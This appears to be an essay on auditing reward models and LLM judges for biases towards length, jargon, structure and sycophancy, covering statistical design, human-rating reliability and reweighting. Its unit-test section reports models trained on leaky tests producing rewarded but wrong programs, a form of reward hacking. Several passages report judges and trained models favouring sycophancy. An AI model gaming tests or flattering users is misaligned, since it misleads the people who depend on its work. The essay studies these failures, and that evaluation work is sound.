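On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%. This was 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it does not show favouritism. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues used the probability given to other models' wrong answers as a baseline in reproductions of four earlier papers, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

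### Unit tests and other mechanical checks

Mechanical truth, such as whether a program passes its tests, is the firmest standard because everyone who runs the tests gets the same result. But the tests can be too weak. The MBPP collection, which supplied the problems for the code audit, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models with the original tests as the reward. For one model, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (36.4% to 60.5%). More data doesn't average such errors out, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

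The code audit is less exposed to this problem because its buggy programs had to fail at least one of three tests. However, it discarded altered programs that passed all three, so its results don't cover bugs the tests missed.

A more serious limit is that unit tests can only rank answers that differ in correctness. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, comments raised the score of correct programs by 0.083, and no unit test can determine whether that is too much. The increase may be justified for someone who has to maintain the code. Tests do reveal a scoring error when a commented program that fails outscores a terse one that works, at least for a user who needs the code to run.

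Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such mechanical test. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. This is a bad result by the mechanical standard, but if people also care about style, some of what the judges reward may be real quality that these measures don't capture.

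### Human preference in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues used human preference as their standard. They studied five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite answers using the double-rewrite method of *RATE*, producing one version with more of the attribute and one with less. Four reward models, three LLM judges and three people per pair compared the two versions. Three of the paper's authors rated the vagueness pairs, which involved questions about language-processing research.

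The paper reports two measures:

- skew: the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the attribute
- miscalibration: the share of pairs in which the scorer disagrees with the majority of the human raters

Structure had the largest effect on the reward models and the smallest miscalibration, at about 15%. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. The reward models preferred the version with jargon in only 47.5% of pairs, but people preferred it in just 20.9%, and miscalibration was above 50%, as it was for vagueness. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. The LLM judges showed a marked preference for sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

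Miscalibration is not the size of a bias towards the attribute. Write m for the scorer's skew and h for people's. If the scorer's choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree in this share of pairs:

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

For jargon this is 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%. The reward models therefore matched people's choices no better than chance. Because they favored jargon more often than people did, they had to disagree with people on at least 26.6% of pairs, the gap between the two skews. The remaining disagreements went in both directions and canceled out in that gap. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below people's, but miscalibration was still 40.6%.

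The training data may explain part of the reward models' preference for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four models. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the experiment. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, but the experiment tried to hold content fixed. A reward model could therefore fit its training data accurately and still favor jargon more than people do when nothing else differs.

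### An attempted repair

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per attribute. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for miscalibration.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
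|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed. Miscalibration clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, and it may have become worse for structure and sycophancy. The new examples always put the attribute in the rejected answer, so they train a reward model to penalize it. This makes sense for jargon, but the reward models already favored structure about as much as people did. *BiasReducer* (2026), a later method, determines which attributes matter for a given dataset and corrects only those.

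### Two findings about length

*RATE* found that length affects reward model scores much less than naive comparisons suggest, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models overvalue length. These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose that long answers in a dataset score 0.8 higher than short ones, that lengthening a given answer raises its score by 0.2, and that people would lower the score by 0.3 for the same change. *RATE* would compare the 0.8 with the 0.2 and find that the naive estimate is too large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would compare the 0.2 with the −0.3 and find that the reward model values length more than people do.

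The 60.1% skew is also compatible with a small effect, because skew measures how often the longer version wins, regardless of the margin. A small causal effect can still be a bias, since people might want length to have no effect or a negative one.

### Do the ratings express preferences?

Human preference can serve as a standard only if people have preferences about the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that a question's wording can shape an opinion formed on the spot.

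The paper looks for both problems in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings that one person gave to near-identical items (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 such pairs (35.7%) differed by that much. This percentage overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of the pairs contain requests that differ in severity. Among the 281 pairs of ratings for equivalent requests, 29.2% differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

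Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer very different ratings. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

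Averaging over many people would remove random inconsistency, but two results from PluriHarms suggest that the inconsistency is not random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. These results are less convincing than the repeated ratings. PluriHarms measures inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varies. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme would therefore count as inconsistent. The verdicts also come from simulated panels of five, and any two such panels will disagree about some borderline requests.

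This evidence concerns ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose between two answers, but on some attributes they agreed very little. The paper scores agreement as 1 when all three raters agree and as ⅔ when two do, after removing pairs without a clear majority. Three people tossing coins would average

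¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%

Agreement among the raters averaged 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. Chance agreement is a little below 75% because raters could also answer "tie", but they still hardly agreed beyond chance on length and sycophancy.

The raters leaned towards shorter answers overall, which supports the claim that the reward models favour length more than people do. But the majority of three nearly random votes is a poor guide to which answer is better in a particular pair. Random votes also increase miscalibration, so even an excellent scorer could not bring it close to zero. They move people's measured skew closer to 50% as well, so the true gaps between models and people for length and jargon may be wider than the measured ones. Inconsistency that depends on how a question is worded is harder to deal with, because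 adding raters doesn't remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items twice. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The method requires annotators who rate hundreds of items, but most annotators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* could judge at most three pairs per attribute.

Even firm preferences may be a poor target. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 chatbot comparisons, reports that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that models trained on their pooled choices still learn sycophancy.

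### A second model as the standard

A strong language model is cheaper and more consistent than human raters as the reference, but it may share the biases of the scorer under test. If both add 0.3 to the score of a longer response, the difference between their length effects is zero and the audit finds no bias. A gap between the two effects indicates that at least one of the models is biased, but not which one.

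Using a panel of models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such error.

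Choosing more accurate models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

The shared faults can include the attributes that auditors study. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and a panel of three LLM judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at 0.44. Checking whether the judges agreed with one another would not have revealed this difference. The same concern applies to methods that use language models to search for unknown biases, such as *BiasScope* (2026).

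### Steps for novices and experts

The deserved effect of an attribute can also differ between readers. For example, two answers might explain how to undo a change in a version-control program, one giving the command in a sentence and the other spreading the same command over five numbered steps. The steps might be worth 1 point to a novice and −0.2 to an expert, who only has more to read. A scorer that can't tell novices from experts would add the average, 0.4, for the steps every time.

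| Readers | Deserved effect | Scorer's effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novices | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 90% novices | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.48 |
| 50% novices | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10% novices | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| All experts | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The same scorer undervalues steps on a beginners' forum and overvalues them in a tool for professional programmers. If half the readers are novices and half are experts, its average bias is zero, although its score is wrong by 0.6 for every reader.

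Whether that is a fault in the scorer depends on the prompt. If the user writes "I've never used this before", the scorer has the information it needs, and the auditor can cross the format with the user's stated experience. The deserved interaction is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2 and the scorer's is zero, so the bias is the missing interaction. If the prompt contains no clue about the reader, no scorer can be right for both groups, and the auditor can only compare the scorer with an average over a stated mix of readers.

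None of the three standards settles the case until the auditor decides who the readers are. A mechanical check of the command passes both answers, although an experimenter could measure how many novices complete the task with each. A second model may assume a particular kind of reader, and other models may share that assumption. With human raters, the result depends on whom the auditor recruits, and a majority vote hides the split between novices and experts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in preference datasets come from sources such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, which contradicts the usual assumption that they are noise.

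The result of the jargon test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* may depend on who the raters were. GPT-4o was asked to write one version for "a technically proficient audience" and another that non-experts could easily understand. Crowdworkers who had not been selected for knowledge of the subject preferred the technical version in 20.9% of pairs. Specialists might have preferred it more often, so the result shows only that the reward models favor jargon more than general readers do. An auditor of a scorer for a medical or legal product would need to repeat the comparison with doctors or lawyers.

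## How many items, and what counts as no effect

An auditor measures an effect on a limited number of prompts, and other prompts would have given a different figure. Suppose an LLM judge rates a short and a long answer to one question a thousand times each, and the long answer averages 0.4 points more. Those ratings precisely measure how the judge scores these two texts, but they provide almost no evidence about how length affects its scores in general. On another question the long answer might average 0.3 points less, and more ratings on the first question would not show that.

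### Prompts as a random sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's thought experiment. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher picks some of each, tests a large group of people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Both findings would hold up with any number of new participants, as long as the words stayed the same, because the error bars allow for the choice of people but not the choice of words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests with this flaw can, in extreme cases, give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

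The wording of a question can have the same effect. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appears in random lists of 15 fruit names. It was right on 61.2% of 500 lists, and the usual formula gives a margin of about 4 points either way. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4 was right on 88.6%. The margin covered only the choice of lists. GPT-4 is an old model now, but this problem with the margin is general.

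Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out the standard remedy, a mixed model, which combines quantities that are the same for every item with quantities that vary at random between items. For an audit in which a judge rates two versions of an answer to each prompt, the simplest such model is

rating = μ + a_i + (β + b_i)x + e

Here μ is the overall average, x is ½ for the version with the attribute and −½ for the version without it, and β is the average effect, which the auditor wants to know. For prompt i, a_i is how far both versions score above or below the average, b_i is how far the effect differs from β, and e is the noise in a single call to the judge.

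With r calls per version, the difference between the two average ratings for prompt i is

d_i = β + b_i + (average noise with the attribute − average noise without it)

The term a_i has cancelled, as would the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt. The remaining random terms are independent, so their variances add:

variance of d_i = σ_b² + 2σ_e²/r

The estimate of β is the mean of n such differences, and its standard error is

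SE = √[(σ_b² + 2σ_e²/r) / n]

Adding prompts reduces both variance terms under the root, while adding calls per prompt reduces only the noise term. The standard deviation of the n differences, divided by √n, estimates the whole expression, so the auditor doesn't need to know either variance.

An analyst who fits the model with software has to include b_i, which statisticians call a random slope. Without slopes, the software treats repeated calls on one prompt as independent evidence about the average effect. The sample code in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) has only random intercepts, the a_i, but the paper advises adding slopes if the condition varies within items, as it always does in a paired audit.

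### More calls or more prompts

Suppose an attribute's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.4. The last column below shows the standard error an analyst would report if they treated every call as independent.

| Prompts | Calls per version | Total calls | Standard error | Naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
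| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.113 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Making ten calls per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error by about a sixth, and making a thousand per prompt reduces it hardly any further. Spreading the same total of 1,000 calls over 500 prompts reduces it by two thirds. If the true effect were 0.2, the 95% interval from 50 prompts with ten calls each would include zero more than half the time.

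Consistent scores across repeated calls are also poor evidence that a judge is good, because a useless judge can repeat its scores too. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot with 20 responses in which a judge gave the same scores on both occasions, so its reliability coefficient was 1.000.

Repetition makes more sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt with its two checked answers costs C and a call costs c, the most economical number of calls per version is

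r = (σ_e/σ_b) √(C/c)

In the example, with a prompt costing 100 times as much as a call, that comes to five.

Published findings on repeated calls look contradictory. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better allocation of the same budget. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from resampling answers usually exceeded the variation between questions. On the 164 questions of HumanEval, averaging repeated answers lowered the typical standard error of the difference between two models from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

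I think the two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. An estimate of one model's accuracy depends on how hard the chosen questions are, but difficulty largely cancels when two similar models answer the same question. An attribute audit also uses differences, but these can vary a lot between items. In the code audit, the effect of comments had a standard deviation of about 0.7 across problems, and the reward model had almost no noise to average away. A pilot with two or three calls per version on a few dozen prompts should show how much the effect varies across prompts and how much scores vary between calls.

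Repeated calls are more useful as a baseline. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how often a judge's verdict changes across repeated runs on unmodified items, and then how often it changes after edits that should not matter, such as paraphrasing the instructions. On 250 MT-Bench items, ignoring changes of up to one point, reordering the scoring criteria changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict 15.9% of the time. Repetition alone changed it 4.0% of the time, so noise could account for about a quarter of the changes seen after reordering.

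A judge that gives consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated can still change them after harmless edits. On Search Arena, where the judge compares two answers to a question that requires a web search, Gemma 3 4B changed 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts on repetition but 13.8% to 16.0% after harmless edits. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so many of its verdicts may have been close enough for any edit to change them. Because these rates count changes in both directions, they measure sensitivity rather than bias.

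### Rewriters, instructions and judge versions

An auditor who uses one template, one rewriting model and one judge instruction has a sample of one of each. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, gives every such source its own variance and divides it by its own count. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to LLM ratings of language learners' responses, with instruction wordings, models and repeated runs as the sources. In simplified form, for an attribute audit with n prompts, w rewriting models and m judges,

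variance of the estimated effect ≈ σ²_prompt/n + σ²_rewriter/w + σ²_judge/m + remainder

The remainder contains the noise of individual calls and the interactions between the sources. If the effect varies between rewriting models with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the auditor uses only one, the standard error for rewriters in general can't fall below 0.2, even with a million prompts. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit in psychology. When the number of stimuli is small and fixed, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the similar point that when judges disagree about which systems on a leaderboard are better, only more judges will help.

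The size of these variances depends on the task. When Hassell and colleagues changed the model that wrote the edits, the rate at which harmless edits changed verdicts moved by only 0.5 percentage points on average, while the rate at which judges detected deliberate damage to an answer moved by 7.5 points. Messing analysed 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. However, these figures apply to the level of the scores. If one judge is harsher than another by a fixed amount, that difference cancels out in comparisons within each judge, so the choice of judge may matter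 less when estimating the effect of an attribute.

Judges also change over time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five version changes shifted the average essay mark, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, so it is a precaution that takes little effort in an audit lasting several weeks.

Whether the formula should include σ²_judge depends on which judges the claim covers. An auditor of one named reward model can treat that model as fixed and leave the term out, but then the result doesn't extend to other reward models.

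### When an audit finds nothing

An interval that includes zero may mean that the attribute has no effect, or only that the audit was small. The minimum detectable effect helps to tell these apart. It is the smallest true effect that a test at the 5% level would find significant 80% of the time:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

In the invented example, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 0.32 points for 50 prompts with ten calls and 0.12 for 500 prompts with one. Solving the formula for the number of prompts gives n = (2.8s/MDE)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences. To detect an effect of 0.1 with one call per version, the auditor needs about 750 prompts. The code audit, with 353 problems and a standard deviation of about 0.7, had an MDE of roughly 0.10. Its estimate for comments on correct code was 0.083, and an audit of that size would miss a true effect of 0.083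 about four times in ten.

To show that an effect is negligible, the auditor chooses a margin δ in advance and uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects below −δ or above δ. The usual version, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. Suppose the estimate is 0.02 and the margin is 0.1. With 500 prompts, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the effect counts as negligible. With 50 prompts and ten calls, it runs from −0.17 to 0.21, so the data don't show whether the effect is negligible.

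The margin for "no effect" should depend on how the scores will be used. A reward difference of 0.1 moves a preference from 50% to 52.5%, which hardly matters in a single comparison but might in a long training run. *LLM Judges as Raters* used an equivalence test to examine the hypothesis that changing the judge version can shift severity while agreement with human markers stays within 0.02. The results refuted the hypothesis in four of the five cases.

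Planted effects, like the disparities that Vohra and Ravikiran recovered reliably only at the larger sizes, test more of the procedure. Adding 0.1 to the scores of half the answers tests only the statistics, while planting a flaw in the text also tests the rewriting and the judge. In the MT-Bench audit by Hassell and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the formatting violations that the tool had inserted, so it would not be very reassuring to find that harmless changes of format didn't affect its judgments either.

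### Pairs of identical answers

When a judge compares an answer with an exact copy, the correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a test, named after the small current that flows in a light sensor in the dark. Two judges compared duplicated answers to 102 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, under a neutral and a strict instruction. Neither judge preferred one copy over the other under either instruction.

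Zero failures do not imply a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 102 pairs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.9%, below the 5% limit that Usami and colleagues set in advance. Another judge had no failures on 485 further prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.6%. A single test needs at least 59 pairs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and allowing for four tests raises this to 86.

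When Usami and colleagues later tested gpt-oss-120b on the original 102 prompts, it preferred one of the copies twice under the neutral instruction. Its failure rate of 2.0% was under the limit, but the upper bound was 6.0%, so they did not certify it. They add that this does not show that the true rate is above 5%.

A judge that called every comparison a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also paired each answer with one that the benchmark labels as worse. They required the lower bound on the judge's success rate to be at least 75%. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82.4% of the time under the neutral instruction but only 58.8% under the strict one, mainly because the number of ties it declared in 204 comparisons rose from one to 67.

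A count of calls can be misleading when prompts are repeated. In an earlier part of the study, Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers, for a pooled failure rate of 67%. The 80 blank pairs were two prompts repeated 40 times each, so they are closer to two observations than to 80.

Pairs of identical texts are no use for testing an ordinary reward model, which gives both texts the same score, and they are an easy test for a judge. An attribute audit needs pairs that differ in wording but not in quality, which are harder to certify. Usami and colleagues certified 96 pairs of small programs by checking that both programs in each pair gave the same output for every permitted input. Three judges called every pair a tie, but they had been told to ignore style, and the programs came from only eight templates.

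### Interactions and many attributes

An interaction needs four times as many independent answers as a main effect of equal size. This is because the difference of differences adds and subtracts four cell means in full, while a main effect is half of a similar sum, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four. An interaction half as large as the main effect needs 16 times as many answers.

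Pairing can change this ratio, as it did in the code audit, where the interaction was more precise than either of the comment effects it came from. When every prompt has every version, the auditor can calculate a difference of differences for each prompt and use the standard deviation of those values.

Testing many attributes causes a different problem, which is false positives. If 20 attributes have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Suppose five attributes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30.

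- The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.05/5 = 0.01 and accepts one.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It accepts two.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/5, and accepts the k smallest. Here that is four.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for attributes worth studying further, and Holm suits a published accusation of bias. The auditor has to correct for every test they ran, including tests of interactions.

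Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, applied a version of Benjamini–Hochberg to 26 reward models and ten kinds of edit. Five edits changed the prompt, such as by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five changed the answers, such as by translating them or adding markdown. For each pair of answers, they calculated how much the edit changed the Bradley–Terry probability that the better one is preferred. If an edit had no effect, a fall of 0.1 would be as likely as a rise of 0.1. They therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random many times, and the p-value is roughly the share of these rounds that gave a fall at least as strong as the real one.

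On the chat prompts of RM-Bench, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, and typos in the prompt did so for 11. Zang and colleagues also trained language models with ten of the reward models, in both clean and perturbed conditions. Reward models with larger measured weaknesses produced worse results in perturbed training (a rank correlation of −0.88). However, the ten were chosen as five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle of the range tends to strengthen a correlation.

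The test flags only falls in confidence. It did not flag Markdown, which raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by about half a standard deviation, though this would matter to an auditor who wants to know what a scorer responds to. The effect size is also hard to interpret, because it is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. An average fall of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an effect size of 1.0, while an average fall of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 gives 0.25.

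More seriously, a reward model passes whenever the test detects no significant fall, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 passed on all ten edits, even though four of its effect sizes were between 0.17 and 0.20 and the test flagged another model for an effect of 0.109. An equivalence test with a margin in units of probability would probably have left those four results undecided.

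## What synthetic answers miss

Adding prompts makes an audit more precise, but the answers the auditor writes for those prompts may be unlike any the scorer grades in practice. In a crossed set, for example, short answers are correct exactly as often as long ones, which is rarely true of ordinary answers.

### Brunswik's objection

The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised this objection to factorial experiments in the 1940s and 1950s. People often judge something they can't observe directly, such as how far away an object is, from cues only loosely related to it. The cues tend to occur together, and people come to rely on the ones that have worked before. An experimenter who crosses the cues removes the correlations that made this reliance sensible and creates combinations that nobody has ever seen. Brunswik proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from a person's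 ordinary surroundings just as they sample people.

Scorer Q, the invented scorer that responds only to length, shows how much this can matter. In the collection described at the start, 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones were correct. For one long and one short answer drawn at random, the chance that only the long one is correct is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that only the short one is correct is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Q always picks the long answer, so when exactly one of the two is correct, Q picks it 0.48/0.56 = 86% of the time. In a crossed set, Q picks it 50% of the time. On Brunswik's view, the 86% describes how well Q works in its own environment, and the 50% describes how well it works in one that the experimenter made up.

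Real reward models may have learned some of their preferences this way, such as the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. A separate problem is that synthetic answers can combine features that rarely occur together. A reward model's training data includes few comparisons involving a one-sentence answer with four headings, so its score for such an answer is an extrapolation.

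The reply is that auditors can identify causes by breaking the correlations. As long as length and correctness go together, nobody can tell Q from a scorer that checks the facts. Q's 86% success rate also depends on long answers being correct more often. A language model in training can learn to write long wrong answers, and Q's success rate would then fall towards its 50% on the crossed set. Brunswik's objection is stronger against the next step, in which the auditor averages over the crossed cells and reports the result as the effect in ordinary use.

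### An average over which cases?

In the code audit, comments raised the reward by 0.083 for correct programs and by 0.154 for buggy ones. If a share p of the programs is correct, the average effect is

0.083p + 0.154(1 − p) = 0.154 − 0.071p

| Share of programs that are correct | Average effect of comments |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 |
| 50% | 0.119 |
| 90% | 0.090 |

The crossed design gives the middle row because it contains equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. A strong language model's programs might be closer to the bottom row, and a weak one's to the top. The coefficient of p is the interaction between comments and correctness, so without an interaction the mix would make no difference. Here the average must lie between 0.083 and 0.154 whatever the mix, and an auditor may decide the range is narrow enough to ignore.

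The mix of prompts can matter far more. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured how rewriting an answer as a list changed its score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model. The average change was 0.02 (±0.14) on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but 2.30 (±0.28) on 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task. An auditor who tested only the broad mixture would have concluded that lists don't affect this model's scores. If a service received one everyday-task request for every nine broad-mixture prompts, the average change would be about 0.25, and with equal numbers it would be 1.16.

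### Reweighting to a target distribution

Political scientists face the same problem with conjoint surveys. de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed drew every level of every attribute with equal probability. They call the result a uniform AMCE, and contrast it with a population AMCE, which weights each combination of attributes by how often it occurs in the population of interest. The gap between the two is

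Σ (effect at this combination − effect at a reference combination) × (target share − uniform share)

The gap is therefore large only when there is an interaction and the target distribution is far from uniform. With buggy code as the reference and nine tenths of the programs correct, the gap is −0.071 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.028, which lowers the average from 0.119 to 0.090.

The main example de la Cuesta and colleagues use is an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people chose between imaginary candidates described by 13 attributes. For candidates running for Congress, being a woman had no detectable effect (−0.09 percentage points, with an interval from −1.71 to 1.48). Because the experiment drew all attributes uniformly, two thirds of its Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. De la Cuesta and colleagues looked up 296 real Republican legislators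 and found that three held either position. When they weighted the candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, both of which the uniform average had hidden. For presidential candidates, the weighting changed little, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

The simplest way to apply the weights is to draw the profiles from the target distribution in the first place. If the researcher knows only how common each attribute is, and not which attributes occur together, drawing each one independently at its real frequency can be enough. Suppose the effect of comments on a program's score is

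a + b × (program is correct) + c × (program is long)

The average effect is then a + b × P(correct) + c × P(long), whether or not long programs are more often correct. If there were also a term for programs that are both correct and long, the average would depend on how often the two occur together. Drawing attributes independently is therefore safe only if there are no three-way or higher interactions, and de la Cuesta and colleagues provide a test for such interactions.

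The researcher can also run a uniform experiment, fit a model with two-way interactions, and apply the weights afterwards, but this is less precise. If half of 1,000 independent measurements of an effect come from correct code, and 90% of the code in the target population is correct, the weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average of 610 measurements.

Measuring the mix of correct and incorrect answers often takes little work. If people check 300 ordinary programs and find 70% correct, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. An error of that size changes the average effect of comments by less than 0.004.

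Reweighting can't show how a reward model scores combinations of attributes that the experiment left out, such as concise answers with markdown in RM-Bench. Reweighting also assumes that the experimenter's version of an attribute matches the version in the target population. In the code audit, the effect of comments on correct code ranged from +0.083 to −1.150 depending on their style, so knowing that 40% of ordinary programs have comments is of little use if those comments follow a different style. Reweighting can't correct for an attribute that nobody recorded, either.

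### Swiss votes on citizenship

Researchers have rarely been able to compare the effects in a conjoint survey with the same effects in real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities made this possible because they used to decide citizenship applications by referendum. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked people to judge hypothetical immigrants and compared how the immigrants' attributes affected these judgments with how the same attributes had affected the referendums. The effects estimated from the surveys closely matched the real ones. The most accurate survey design showed two immigrants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of those from the referendums.

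The agreement between the survey answers and the votes is encouraging, since the survey took place years later and nothing depended on the answers. Other settings may not show similar agreement. In at least one comparison, vignette answers about hiring corresponded poorly to what employers did.

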